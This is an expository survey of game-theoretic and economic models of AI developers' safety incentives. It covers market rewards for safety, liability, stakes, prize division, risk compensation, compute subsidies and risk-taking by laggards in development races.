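Markets can divide a reward without any promise. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a company that provides an AI model and several competing firms that build products on it. The firms might be travel agencies that use it in customer-service chatbots. If a chatbot gives unqualified legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency may lose reputation or pay a fine. The analysis covers everyday accidents of this kind and leaves out catastrophes. Events unfold in four stages:

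1. The provider decides how much safety training to do.
2. Each firm bargains with the provider over the fee for using the model.
3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add for its own product.
4. The firms choose how much to produce, and prices adjust to demand.

In the basic version, only the firms pay for accidents. The provider still has a reason to invest, because a safer model saves the firms money and the provider can collect part of that saving through its fee.

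Suppose that doubling the amount of safety data halves the number of accidents. Each firm then aims for a total safety level of

√(bA/λ),

where b measures what accidents cost the firm, A is how strongly its profit falls when its unit costs rise, and λ is the price of safety data. The firm adds only what the provider has not supplied. If it aims for 50 units and the provider supplies 30, it adds 20. If the provider supplies 40, it adds 10, and its product is no safer than before. The provider's extra work has crowded out the firm's own. Total safety rises only when the provider supplies more than 50.

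A provider with more bargaining power keeps more of what its safety work saves, so it invests more. Below 50 units, this only moves the work from the firms to the provider. Tsoy finds that the provider may also invest too little for the industry as a whole. Suppose the firms pay a flat subscription and still do some safety training themselves, and the provider must quadruple its data to double its usefulness to them. A provider that keeps half of the savings then collects a quarter of the data that would maximise the industry's total profit. The firms would gain by jointly paying for more data, but each bargains with the provider separately.

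Competition among the firms has two opposing effects on safety. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes customers from its rivals. With moderately similar products (0.5 on a scale where 1 means identical), ten firms each aim for twice the safety that would maximise their joint profit. Competition for market share therefore makes products safer in this model, whereas in the race models it makes them more dangerous because safety always reduces performance. But competition also leaves each firm with fewer sales, and so with less to gain from safety. Going from two firms to ten lowers each firm's safety target by a third.

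The provider's work serves every firm at once, so the provider has more reason to invest when there are more firms. If the provider does all the safety work, going from two firms to ten raises safety by about 30%.

Rivalry between providers is closer to the race among AI developers. Tsoy argues that additional providers lower fees without changing safety investment, as long as switching between them is costly. This seems to hold only if a provider keeps its customers. If a rival takes half of them, the same formulas give about a fifth less safety when the provider does all the safety work, because fewer customers share the cost. Dividing the market among developers could therefore weaken even the kind of safety that customers want.

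### When customers cannot see safety

Firms in this market pursue safety because accidents cost them money. If customers seldom notice accidents or seldom blame the firm, b is smaller, and reducing b to a quarter of its value halves each firm's safety target. Tsoy shows that the results apply separately to each kind of accident. Firms would therefore add no training against failures that cost them nothing.

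According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source. For example, if someone uses an AI system to make intimate images of another person without consent, the victim is not the company's customer. A company that delays a release for more testing can also lose market share.

The race model of Emery-Xu and colleagues makes it possible to put rough numbers on this. Suppose a unit of safety costs a unit of performance, but customers who can see it reward it as if it were w units of performance. Cutting a corner then brings only 1 − w of its usual advantage, and level rivals choose a safety of

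s = 2 / (me(1 − w)),

or 1 if that is smaller. With a decisiveness m of 10 and e = 1, safety is 0.2 if customers see nothing, 0.4 if w is 0.5 and complete if w is 0.8. The same holds for market shares if companies are risk-neutral.

For catastrophic risks, w is probably small. Customers can't observe a small chance of disaster the way they can count a chatbot's mistakes. Even if they could, they would gain little from choosing the safer developer, because a disaster at another developer would hit them anyway.

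Liability can replace some of the missing reward. In Tsoy's model, moving existing liability from the firms to the provider changes only the fee, because the provider passes the cost on. New liability raises safety if training can prevent most of the accidents. Otherwise, it mainly makes the business less profitable, which reduces investment.

### A stake that survives losing

A developer's stake can make it careful even if its customers don't reward safety. A simplified version of Gan's payoff shows why. Let S be the probability that no disaster happens, P the developer's chance of winning, Z the extra reward for winning and B the stake. The developer expects

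S × (B + PZ).

Suppose a riskier system would raise P by a small amount p and lower S by a small fraction h. The developer gains if pZ is more than h(B + PZ), which means that

h < pZ / (B + PZ).

The right-hand side is the largest risk the developer will accept, and it falls as B rises. If B is zero, Z cancels and the limit is p/P, whatever the size of the prize. For two level rivals and one extra percentage point of winning chance, the limits are:

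| Extra reward for winning | Stake | Largest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 2% |
| 50 | 0 | 2% |
| 100 | 50 | 1% |
| 50 | 50 | 0.67% |
| 50 | 25 | 1% |

Without a stake, halving the prize changes nothing, because it halves both what the developer could gain by winning and what it could lose in a disaster. Adding a stake increases only the possible loss. But a smaller prize makes a developer that has a stake more careful, which is why the donation to worthless causes reduced risk when the loser had its own business. The last row splits a fixed 100 into 75 for the winner and 25 for the loser. Each developer still expects 50, as in the first row, but accepts only half the risk.

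A valuable business counts as a stake only if the company would still have it if a rival won the contest, but not after a disaster. Suppose a company has a business worth 50 that a rival would destroy by winning. The company then has 150 if it wins and nothing if it loses, so it accepts a 2% risk, as it would without the business. Money already paid to shareholders also makes no difference, because they keep it whatever happens.

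Economists similarly argue that banks tend to be more careful when they have more to lose. The stake can also be a stream of income. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms earn profits until a disaster ends them for both, and if the danger is high enough, constant racing is no longer an equilibrium.

### When the most reckless developer sets the risk

A stake gives less protection if the overall danger depends only on the riskiest system. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, begins with a fear during the Manhattan Project that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone, including the winners. In his model, each player chooses how powerful to make its version of a technology. If any version exceeds an unknown threshold, a catastrophe hits all players. Otherwise, the ratio form of the contest success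 function determines each player's chance of winning, or its market share.

Losing without a catastrophe is worth 0, a catastrophe −1, and winning a positive amount π. This is the same as having a stake of 1 and an extra reward of π for winning. If the risk of catastrophe rises in proportion to the power of the strongest version, the least dangerous equilibrium between two players has these risks:

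| Decisiveness | Prize is a tenth of the stake | Prize is a twentieth of the stake |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7% | 4% |
| 30 | 42% | 27% |

Doubling the stake relative to the prize nearly halves the risk in the less decisive contest but reduces it by only about a third in the more decisive one. Polborn proves that, for any positive prize, all players take the maximum risk if the contest is decisive enough. A large stake therefore can't guarantee caution if small advantages decide the contest.

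In any equilibrium of this model where players do not randomise, all players choose the same level of power, even if some have much more to lose than others. A player with a less powerful version can match the most powerful one without adding danger, so having more to lose gives it no reason to hold back. The player that values winning most relative to what it has to lose sets the level for everybody. Maximum risk is also always an equilibrium, because no player can reduce the danger by holding back alone.

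In Gan's model, by contrast, every lab adds its own risk, so a lab with a large stake still has a reason to slow down when its rivals do not. Polborn's assumption seems to fit better if the danger is a capability threshold beyond which any system is uncontrollable, and Gan's if each system can fail independently.

### Useful effort and new entrants

Sharing the prize can also discourage useful work. Splitting a fixed prize of 100 into 75 for the winner and 25 for the loser halves both the incentive to make safe improvements and the risk a developer will accept. A stake from outside the contest doesn't change the extra reward for winning, so it discourages only risky improvements.

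The windfall model cannot show such a loss because its firms have fixed capabilities. O'Keefe and colleagues require, among other things, that their clause always leave companies a reason to earn more and keep them competitive with companies that have not signed. A top rate of 50% fits both requirements better than the full pledge that makes the modelled race safest.

Slowing down can also be harmful. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that advantages for the first company to deploy can lead to premature releases, but that companies may also wait too long so they can learn from their rivals' experiments instead of running their own.

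Another worry is that rewards for losers attract more competitors. Whether they do depends on who pays for them. Suppose that entering a contest costs 12 and the winner gets 100. At most eight identical firms can then expect to cover their costs. If a government added 5 for every loser, the limit would rise to 13. Dividing the original 100 more evenly would leave it at eight, because the average reward would be the same.

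Weaker firms benefit from an even division of a fixed prize. In a contest among ten firms for a prize of 100, a firm with a 2% chance of winning has an expected payoff of 2 if the winner takes everything. If the winner gets half and all ten firms split the rest equally, that firm's expected payoff is 6.

The models disagree about how additional competitors affect risk. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that spreading the same resources over more firms makes the race more dangerous. Gan also considers a case in which each lab adds its own hazard. Each lab may then race less hard as the number of labs grows, but total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates, from one lab to five.

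Polborn concludes the opposite, that the risk is highest with two competitors as long as the prize is worth no more than the stake. With more rivals, a small increase in power is less likely to win the contest, while a catastrophe is just as bad for each player. Adding a third identical player to the contest with a decisiveness of 3 and a prize worth a tenth of the stake lowers the risk from 6.7% to 6.1%. But if the prize is worth half of the newcomer's stake, the risk rises to 22%, because the other two match the newcomer's power. Rewards for losers could therefore increase the risk if they attract companies with little to lose.

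## Models of what developers do when safety becomes cheaper

In the models above, the safety technology is fixed and developers choose how much risk to accept. If the technology improves, how much of the safety gain is offset depends on how much more capability developers then choose. Competition can lead them to choose more, but even a developer without rivals may increase capability.

### A developer without rivals

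Trammell models a single lab that decides how capable a system to build after other people have done an amount S of safety work. Let C be the system's capability above the highest level that is certain to be safe. Everyone survives with probability

e^(−C/S),

so capability adds to the danger and safety work reduces it. If everyone survives, the lab gets C + k. A catastrophe counts as zero, so k is the value that the lab puts on life without AI, compared with a catastrophe. (This k has nothing to do with decisiveness.)

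A small increase in capability raises the lab's payoff at a proportional rate of 1/(C + k) and lowers the chance of survival at a proportional rate of 1/S. The lab chooses the capability at which the two rates are equal, C = S − k, or zero if S is smaller than k.

When k = 1 and S = 2, the lab chooses a capability of 1, and the chance of survival is 61%. If safety work then doubled to S = 4 and the lab built the same system, the chance of survival would rise to 78%. But the lab now prefers a capability of 3, so the chance falls to 47%, an offset of 178%.

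Doubling S halves the proportional loss from extra capability. The lab therefore adds capability until the proportional gain has halved too, which happens when C + 1 doubles from 2 to 4. This means C triples, from 1 to 3. Because capability triples while safety work only doubles, C/S rises, and the danger rises with it.

The result changes with k:

| Value of life without AI (k) | Survival at S = 2 | Survival at S = 4 | Offset |
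|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 47% | 178% |
| 0 | 37% | 37% | 100% |
| −1 | 22% | 29% | 75% |

Trammell considers a positive k the usual case, because most people would rather live without AI than die in a catastrophe. A lab with a higher k is safer at both levels of safety work, but it also offsets more of the improvement, because its caution at S = 2 leaves it more room to become less cautious.

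Trammell explains the result by comparing the effect of safety work to a fall in price. At S = 4 the lab can have twice as much capability as at S = 2 for the same chance of survival, as if the price of capability had halved. When carrots become cheaper, a shopper will probably buy more carrots, but may buy more or fewer potatoes. Similarly, the lab will probably choose more capability, but its chance of survival may rise or fall.

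This happens because a system with C = 0 is already certain to be safe, so safety work cannot make it any safer. Safety work can only help at higher levels of capability, so it tends to give a lab an incentive to increase capability.

### When more capability is no longer useful

The lab in this example always gains from more capability. If there is a performance ceiling at C = 1, the lab reaches it at S = 2 and stays there when S rises to 4. Survival then goes from 61% to 78%, and the safety improvement counts in full. With k = 1, the chances of survival are:

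| Safety work (S) | Without a ceiling | With a ceiling at C = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 72% | 72% |
| 2 | 61% | 61% |
| 4 | 47% | 78% |
| 10 | 41% | 90% |

With the ceiling, survival first falls and then recovers, as in Trammell's aeroplane example. Even at S = 10, survival is lower than at S = 1, when the lab would not build anything dangerous.

Trammell thinks this U-shape is typical, although he finds the sudden change at the ceiling implausible. The benefits of capability usually fade gradually, so a little compensation should remain. How much depends on how far people are from the point where more recklessness stops helping them. Airlines are close to that point because passengers would gain little from faster, more careless flying, whereas a racing driver can win by going slightly faster. Heroin is an extreme case because its danger keeps most people from using it.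 It currently kills fewer people than alcohol, but Trammell expects that if it became as safe as alcohol, more people would eventually use it than now drink, and more would die.

Some safety work avoids the problem. Suppose a technique doubles S, but only for systems with capability up to 1. Starting from S = 2, the lab's expected payoff from its planned system rises from 1.21 to 1.56, while anything more capable is still worth less than 1.21. So the lab keeps its plan, and survival rises to 78% without any ceiling. Trammell recommends looking for work of this kind, which makes moderately capable systems safer without doing the same for the most capable ones. But he also gives a reason to do the opposite, which is that labs already put more effort into the systems they are about to release, so outside help with those systems is more likely to crowd out the labs' own work.

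Mistakes about safety can lower survival without changing the direction of the effect. A lab that always believes S is twice its true value chooses C = 2S − k. With k = 1, survival is 22% at S = 2 and 17% at S = 4, so safety work still backfires, from a much lower starting point. Overrating a single new technique causes a larger drop. If the technique raises S from 2 to 2.1 but the lab believes S is now 4, the lab builds a system with a capability of 3, and survival falls from 61% to 24%.

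### Do developers hold back enough for this to matter?

Safety work can weaken restraint only if the danger is holding developers back. One critic, replying to Trammell, doubts that it is and thinks the world may develop AI at almost full speed until it either succeeds or causes a catastrophe. In that case developers have no caution to give up, and safety work is simply good. Trammell largely agrees about the present, but thinks there is a good chance this will change once a system could bring enormous benefits but also carries a large risk.

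Company leaders' statements in 2026 support the critic's view of the present. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, recall that at the World Economic Forum in January, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei agreed but said such a deal would be very hard to enforce. Fudenberg and Koh report in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that in September Amodei called for slower development of AI capabilities, and that several rival chief executives expressed support. These leaders seem to want more caution than competition allows. If so, a modest safety gain would not lead them to give up much restraint, because they are already going faster than they would like.

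The critic's argument would be weaker if companies did agree to slow down, because they would then be holding back on purpose, and a later safety advance could lead them to relax the agreement. The critic accepts that this could realistically happen, but points out that much of today's safety research also helps developers form a common view of how dangerous their systems are. This makes it less likely that one unusually optimistic developer will press ahead, so the research could still reduce risk even where compensation is strong.

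### Adding a rival

A rival makes extra capability more valuable. Suppose two evenly matched companies compete for a prize of 100, so each expects 50. One could make an improvement that raises its chance of winning by 2 percentage points but adds 5 points to the risk of disaster. The higher chance of winning would add about 2 to its expected winnings and the extra risk would subtract about 2.5, so the company decides against it. If a new safety technique halves the added risk, the expected loss falls to about 1.25 and the improvement becomes worthwhile. A company without a rival could not raise its chance of winning, so it might leave its system unchanged.

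Competition enlarges the offset in the safety-performance tradeoff model. The model starts from a curve showing the greatest safety a company can achieve at each level of performance. A breakthrough lifts the curve, and competition then pushes companies along the new curve towards more performance and less safety. Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022) turned the model into an interactive tool in *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*.

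According to Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, small safety insights may have no effect on total safety in the model. As safety becomes cheaper, companies at first use the whole gain to increase performance. Total safety rises only once they reach the performance ceiling. After that, any further safety gain goes fully toward total safety. For companies far from the ceiling, only very large improvements are guaranteed to help.

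However, Modeling Cooperation notes that a safety advance could raise the ceiling itself by helping researchers find new technologies that make higher performance possible. Companies at the old ceiling would then increase performance and offset part of the safety gain, though probably less of it than companies that started far below the ceiling.

The special case in which a safety improvement raises the total risk is very unlikely, according to Modeling Cooperation. It requires the improvement to work at every level of performance and one particular formula to decide who wins. The lab in Trammell's model produces the same result without a contest formula, but safety work must still help at every level of capability, and more capability must always be valuable. So how unlikely the special case is depends mostly on how close developers are to a level where safety work stops helping or more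 capability stops being valuable.

Gan's calibrated model gives a more moderate result. Making every lab raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25% lowers the risk from 75% to 53.6%, even though the labs keep racing.

The web app also includes three situations in which safety research can still reduce risk. The first is when an insight does not carry over to higher performance, like the technique that helped only Trammell's moderately capable systems. The second is when only the leader receives the improvement. The third is when the research helps the laggard and the leader is already at the performance ceiling, because a leader below the ceiling could respond to a stronger rival by raising its own performance.

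The related model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) links the response to safety more directly to what the loser gets. Two competing states learn about a technology over time. In each period they can wait, or deploy either a weaker version that they understand well or a stronger one that is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a shared disaster. Greater enmity between the states either raises the risk or leaves it unchanged, but safety improvements start to help sooner when enmity is high.

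An example shows how both can be true. Suppose the weaker version has a 2% risk of disaster and the stronger one 20%. Two very hostile states already choose the stronger version, so a technique that halves its risk lowers the danger they face to 10%. Two less hostile states initially choose the weaker version, but may switch once the stronger one's risk falls to 10%, which would raise their danger from 2% to 10%. The technique would have to bring the stronger version's risk below 2% before these states became safer than they were at the start. Less enmity works like a larger reward for the loser, so the same pattern could appear when a prize is divided more evenly.

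### When computing power becomes cheaper

Safety can also become more affordable because its main input does. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, let each developer buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Performance p and safety s are

p = B × Xₚ^β and s = A × Xₛ^α × p^(−θ),

where Xₚ and Xₛ are the amounts of computing power used for each, and A and B measure how productive it is. Safety is the odds that a developer avoids causing a disaster, so s = 1 means a 50% chance and s = 3 a 75% chance. The exponent θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises.

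If a developer multiplies both inputs by 4, its performance is multiplied by 4^β and its safety by 4^(α − θβ). More computing power therefore makes the system safer only if α is greater than θβ. With α = β = 0.5, performance doubles. A developer that began with a 50% chance of avoiding disaster ends up with a 59% chance if θ = 0.5, 50% if θ = 1, and 33% if θ = 2.

The same condition applies in the contest. When developers are identical, Jensen and colleagues find that cheaper computing power increases safety if α is greater than θβ and reduces it if α is smaller. They found this by solving the model numerically for many combinations of values, and did not prove it in general. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that extra resources can either help or harm, but in their model the effect depends on the number of competitors.

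In the model of Jensen and colleagues, a large enough subsidy to one developer makes a disaster as unlikely as one wishes, because the other developers can no longer compete and the favoured one can concentrate on safety. A smaller subsidy can increase the risk, and so can helping a developer that is only somewhat more careful than its competitors, because they may respond by taking less care. The result for large subsidies also depends on the prize being fixed. A developer that valued performance for its own sake would spend some of the subsidy on performance even after its rivals had fallen far behind. Jensen writes in *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a plain-language summary of the research, that changing prices does not look like an especially promising way to improve safety, and that discounts for developers that pass a safety audit are probably much better.

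### The same breakthrough under two prizes

The following game is an original illustration, not a published model. It shows how the division of the prize can change the response to safety technology. Two identical developers each choose how far to push capability, c, between 0, which adds no danger, and 1, which is the performance ceiling. Everyone survives with probability

e^(−(c₁ + c₂)/S),

where S is the quality of the safety technology. Both developers get nothing if there is a disaster. Otherwise the winner gets w and the loser 1 − w, out of a total prize of 1. The prize spread is 2w − 1, which is 1 for a winner-take-all prize (w = 1) and 0.5 for a split of 75 to 25 (w = 0.75).

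Capability in this game is useful only for winning, so a developer guaranteed the whole prize would choose c = 0 and create no risk.

Suppose first that the ratio form, with a power of 1, determines the winner. A developer's chance of winning is then its share of the total capability. If both developers are at the same c, a small increase in capability adds to one developer's expected reward at the rate (2w − 1)/(4c). It also costs that developer 1/(2S), because it puts an expected reward of one half at risk. Gain and cost balance at

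c = S(2w − 1)/2.

The two developers together then push by S(2w − 1), so the chance of survival is e^(−(2w − 1)), however good the safety technology is. That chance is 37% with the winner-take-all prize and 61% with the split. When the safety technology improves, both developers raise capability in the same proportion, which offsets 100% of the safety gain.

This ends when developers reach the ceiling, which happens at S = 2 if the winner takes everything but only at S = 4 if the prize is split. Raising S from 2 to 4 therefore reduces the risk from 63% to 39% when the winner takes everything. When the prize is split, the risk stays at 39% because developers use the whole safety improvement to catch up in capability.

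With the difference form and a decisiveness of 1, the outcome is more abrupt. A small lead now adds to the chance of winning at a rate of 1/4 whenever the developers are level, however capable their systems already are. Pushing further pays if (2w − 1)/4 is greater than 1/(2S), which means that

S > 2/(2w − 1).

Below that value neither developer pushes at all, and above it both go straight to the ceiling. The change comes at S = 2 for the winner-take-all prize and at S = 4 for the split. These are the risks of disaster under the two forms:

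| Safety technology (S) | Ratio form, winner takes all | Ratio form, 75 to 25 | Difference form, winner takes all | Difference form, 75 to 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 39% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 49% | 39% | 49% | 0% |
| 5 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 10 | 18% | 18% | 18% | 18% |

Sharing the prize never gives the higher risk in this game, but an improvement from S = 3 to S = 5 helps far more under the winner-take-all prize. With the difference form, the improvement cuts the risk from 49% to 33% under winner-take-all and raises it from 0% to 33% when the prize is shared. Developers competing for the whole prize are already at the ceiling, whereas the improvement makes holding back unprofitable for developers who share the prize.

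Even so, the winner-take-all contest only catches up with the shared one, and it does not gain more from every improvement. With the difference form, raising S from 1 to 3 increases the risk from zero to 49% in the winner-take-all contest, while the risk stays at zero when the prize is shared. A more concentrated prize makes developers abandon their restraint earlier, and further safety work has its full effect only after they have done so.

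Because the developers are level, a winner-take-all prize with half the decisiveness would give exactly the same risks as the 75 to 25 split.

### Which assumptions produce the contrast

The jump from no risk to the ceiling comes from assuming that each step in capability is as dangerous as the last. If danger instead grows with the square of c, so that the final steps are the worst, level developers under the difference form choose c = S(2w − 1)/4, which rises gradually with S up to the ceiling. Doubling S from 4 to 8 still reduces the risk under winner-take-all, from 39% to 22%, and raises it under the split, from 12% to 22%.

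The stopping rule in *Racing to Ruin* is similar. Two firms can observe each other's progress, and while both are active they continue at most until the proportional gain in profit from a further advance no longer exceeds the hazard rate, which is the rate at which advancing risks disaster. Suppose the firms' market shares follow the difference form with a decisiveness of 1, which makes this gain one half when the firms are level. If the hazard rate is half the capability level, they stop at a capability of 1 at the latest, where the total risk is 22%. If a safety technique halves the hazard rate at every level, this limit rises to 2, where the total risk is 39%. Fudenberg and Koh also find a minimum capability that the leading firm never stops below, and a lower hazard rate raises that minimum too.

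The performance ceiling matters more to the contrast than the exact shape of the danger. Without a ceiling, the offset in the ratio form would be 100% for either prize at any S, and concentrating the prize would have no compensating benefit. AI developers may never reach a fixed ceiling, since more computing power and better algorithms keep raising the limit. But in the short run, their chips and known methods limit how much performance they can add by accepting more risk.

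The assumption of a fixed prize may also overstate how much sharing reduces risk. In the game, an even split removes every reason to push capability, and so removes all the risk. If more capable systems also enlarge the market, as they do for the lab in Trammell's model, developers have a reason to accept risk even when they split the proceeds equally. Sharing would then reduce only the risk that comes from trying to beat a rival.

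The game also leaves out the extra danger that arises if sharing puts the loser's system into use. Suppose the loser of a winner-take-all contest never deploys its system. The developers push as far as before, because each one's choice affects the danger only if it wins, and a loser gets nothing in any case. But only one system is dangerous, so the risk at S = 5 is 18%. If both systems run because the market is divided, the risk remains at 33%.

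### Safer risks or cheaper caution

The contrast can reverse depending on the kind of safety improvement. In the game, better safety technology helps the most capable systems most and does nothing for a developer that takes no risk. Other techniques make precautions cheaper, which helps developers in proportion to the precautions they take.

The race model of Emery-Xu and colleagues can represent an improvement of this second kind. Level rivals there choose a safety level of 2/(me), where m is decisiveness and e is enmity. If a technique halves the performance cost of safety, the same calculation gives 4/(me). With m = 10, the risks are:

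| Prize | Before the technique | After the technique |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all (e = 1) | 80% | 60% |
| Split of 67 to 33 (e = 0.5) | 60% | 20% |

Developers give up as much performance as before and get twice as much safety for it, so the offset is zero under both prizes. The technique now helps twice as much under the shared prize as under winner-take-all, because developers competing for the shared prize were already taking twice as many precautions. In Trammell's shopper analogy, a technique of this kind lowers the price of survival instead of the price of capability, which helps to explain the difference.

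Real safety work probably both makes caution easier and makes higher capability less risky. An automated test that finds the same faults in a day instead of a month mainly does the first, while a method for controlling systems that would otherwise be too dangerous to release mainly does the second. The control method may be the only protection if developers are going to build those systems anyway, but it is also more likely than the test to persuade a cautious developer to build them.

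*Cooperating against Catastrophe* similarly distinguishes two safety improvements. In its model, a safety threshold rises steadily as research progresses. Two firms can race ahead of the threshold, which exposes both to a shared hazard, or pace themselves and advance along it without risk. Fudenberg and Koh find that a lower hazard beyond the threshold favours racing, while a faster rise in the threshold favours pacing.

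Suppose profits grow by 10% a year if both firms develop at full speed, and the safety threshold rises at half that speed. Racing then adds 5 percentage points to annual profit growth compared with pacing. If the hazard beyond the threshold is a constant 6% a year, two equally advanced firms earn more if both pace than if both race. If a technique halves the hazard to 3%, they earn more if both race. Firms that switch from pacing to racing go from no risk to a 26% chance of disaster over ten years.

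Suppose the hazard stays at 3%, but safety research speeds up until the threshold rises at 80% of full development speed. Racing now adds only 2 points of annual growth, so the firms again do better by pacing together, though they might still fail to coordinate. Fudenberg and Koh show that racing and pacing can both be equilibria over a middle range of hazards, and that when the hazard is low enough, a race remains possible even if safety research almost keeps up with full-speed development.

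## Models of leaders and followers over time

Most of the models above let each developer choose once. In a longer contest, leads grow and shrink, and a developer may take more risk when it falls behind or ease off when it is well ahead. Models with a single choice also leave out the difference between a method that improves performance reliably and one that may produce either a breakthrough or a failure, which matters most to a developer that is losing.

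### Why a competitor that is behind gambles

Suppose A's system will reach a performance of 60. B can reach 50 with a familiar method or try an untested one, which gives 30 or 70 with equal probability. The average is 50 either way. From a prize of 100, B can expect:

| Rule | Familiar method | Untested method |
|---|---|---|
| Best performer takes everything | 0 | 50 |
| Division in proportion to performance | 45.5 | 43.6 |

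If only first place wins a prize, B loses nothing by falling further behind. Under proportional division, a performance of 70 would increase B's share by about 8, but 30 would reduce it by about 12, so B stays with the familiar method. A has no reason to gamble under either rule. If A swapped its certain 60 for an even chance of 40 or 80 while B stayed at 50, A's expected reward would fall from 100 to 50 under winner-take-all and from 54.5 to 53 under proportional division.

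The gamble is attractive because the contest is decisive, not because the prize is undivided. A lottery weighted by performance gives B the same expected rewards as dividing the prize in proportion to performance. But if the exponent in the ratio form is 5 instead of 1, the untested method raises B's chance of winning from 29% to 36%.

Prize spread matters when the gamble might also cause a disaster. Suppose the best performer always wins, B has an even chance of winning if it gambles, and a disaster would leave both with nothing. The largest risk of disaster that B will accept then depends on what it gets for losing:

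| Split of the prize | Largest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| 100 to 0 | Anything short of certain disaster |
| 90 to 10 | 80% |
| 75 to 25 | 50% |
| 60 to 40 | 20% |

*Strategic Choice of Variability in Multiround Contests and Contests with Handicaps* similarly advises contestants, as a general rule, to make their results as variable as possible in a weak position and as predictable as possible in a strong one.

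In a large field, even an average competitor is in a weak position. According to *Modifying Variability and Correlations in Winner-Take-All Contests*, a riskier performance improves a contestant's chance of winning when fewer than half of the contestants win, and a safer one does so when more than half win. Suppose results follow a bell curve and the top tenth of a large field win. A contestant that doubles the spread of its results raises its chance of winning from 10% to 26%. If every contestant does the same, each one's chance returns to 10%, and the results are more variable. The article also recommends making results less correlated with those of other contestants when there are few winners, because a contestant that does well only when everybody else does gains little.

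Two evenly matched rivals cannot gain in this way, since each already wins half the time, but they may still want luck to play a larger part in the contest. Hvide (2002), in *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking*, lets contestants choose both how hard they work and how variable their results are, and finds that they take too much risk and make little effort. *Risk taking and effort provision in tournaments with overconfident players* (2025) explains that they do this because effort matters less when luck matters more, so both can work less. Overconfident players may take less risk than rational ones, because each thinks it is the favourite.

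Cutting corners on safety can also help a developer win, but it has downsides for the developer. By Hvide's reasoning, AI developers that all bet on unproven methods would have less reason to cut corners, because a little extra speed would seldom decide who wins. This would make the race safer only if the unproven methods were no more dangerous than proven ones.

### What the gambles cost everyone else

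A competitor's gamble can be bad for society even if the research isn't dangerous. De Meza and Klette (1986), in *Is the market biased against risky R&D?*, study a winner-take-all patent race. If invention times vary symmetrically around their average, the firms' research is at least as risky as would be best for society, and may be riskier. Suzuki (2010) points out that a problem takes longer to solve if every team picks a risky method and all the methods fail. Prize schemes with milder competition can correct this.

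*Reward Design in Risk-Taking Contests* (2021) models players who each watch their own fortunes rise and fall at random and decide when to stop, going bankrupt if they reach zero. When only the top result earns a prize, players carry on too long, which lowers the average result if the odds are against them. A more equal reward can then be better for a cautious employer. But milder competition has a drawback, because the best single result is always highest when the winner takes everything. Society might want that result from AI developers, but any of the losing gambles could also cause a disaster.

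In this literature, risk means variable performance, not danger. An unusual algorithm may be unlikely to succeed but harmless, while skipping safety tests may reliably speed up a developer. The results apply to AI safety only where choices with more variable performance are also more dangerous, as they may be when a developer releases a system it doesn't yet understand.

### Leads that persist

*Go For Broke or Play it Safe?* (Cabral and Anderson, 2004) models two players who continuously adjust how much risk they take as the gap between them changes. Patient players play safe when they are far enough ahead and take risks when they are far enough behind. Under one further condition, both take risks while neither is far ahead, so one of them soon dominates.

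A laggard may even choose a method it knows is worse. In Cabral (2000), *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect*, two firms choose between research methods, and firms that pick the same method succeed or fail together. Suppose one method works 50% of the time and the other 40%. If both firms use the better method, the gap never closes. If the laggard switches to the worse one, it has a 20% chance of gaining a step on the leader and a 30% chance of falling a step further behind. When the methods are almost equally good and the lead is large, the laggard uses the worse method more often than the leader, and the lead tends to grow.

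The leader would rather copy the laggard. Cabral compares this to sailing, where the leading boat in a two-boat race stays ahead by matching its rival's course. With more boats, the leader can't match them all, and Cabral suspects that research races with several firms are complicated in the same way.

A contest designer can weaken the follower's motive to take risks by paying the loser. *Hail Mary Pass* (2023) studies a risky move in a contest between a leader and a follower, and identifies both desperate and preemptive motives for it. When both motives are considered, giving the whole prize to the winner is optimal only if the designer has a small budget.

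### When a laggard deploys an unsafe technology

The model of Stafford and colleagues, discussed above under risk compensation, adds the possibility of a shared disaster to the laggard's gamble. Two states each have one of three levels of knowledge about a technology, and in every period each has some chance of moving up a level. A state at the top level can deploy the technology without danger. Below that level, a state takes the greatest risk if it deploys the most powerful version it can build. A state one level higher can build an equally powerful version more safely.

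Each state values a disaster at −1, a win at 0 and a loss at −e, where e is enmity. Suppose a laggard will certainly lose if it waits. If it deploys now, it has a 10% chance of winning and a 10% chance of causing a disaster; otherwise it still loses.

When e is 0.6, the chance of winning adds 0.06 to the laggard's expected payoff from deploying. The risk of disaster subtracts 0.04, because a disaster is only 0.4 worse than losing, so the laggard deploys. When e is 0.3, the chance of winning adds 0.03 and the risk subtracts 0.07, so it waits. A very hostile laggard, with e at 0.6, also waits if its technology is so poor that it has only a 5% chance of winning, because that chance adds 0.03 and the risk still subtracts 0.04.

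In the full model waiting is more attractive, because the laggard may catch up. Stafford and colleagues find this pattern over a wide range of values:

| Situation | What the laggard does while behind | What happens to the total risk if it catches up |
|---|---|---|
| Very low enmity | Waits | It stays at zero, because both wait until the technology is safe |
| Moderate enmity, or a laggard with poor technology | Waits | It rises, because both then deploy a less powerful version |
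| High enmity and a capable laggard | Deploys | It falls, because the laggard can get the same performance more safely |

A close race is not always the most dangerous. A capable and hostile laggard can also make the leader more reckless, because the leader may deploy early to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. Outsiders could then reduce the risk by helping the laggard catch up or by helping the leader get too far ahead to be caught. Stafford and colleagues think reducing enmity may work better than either.

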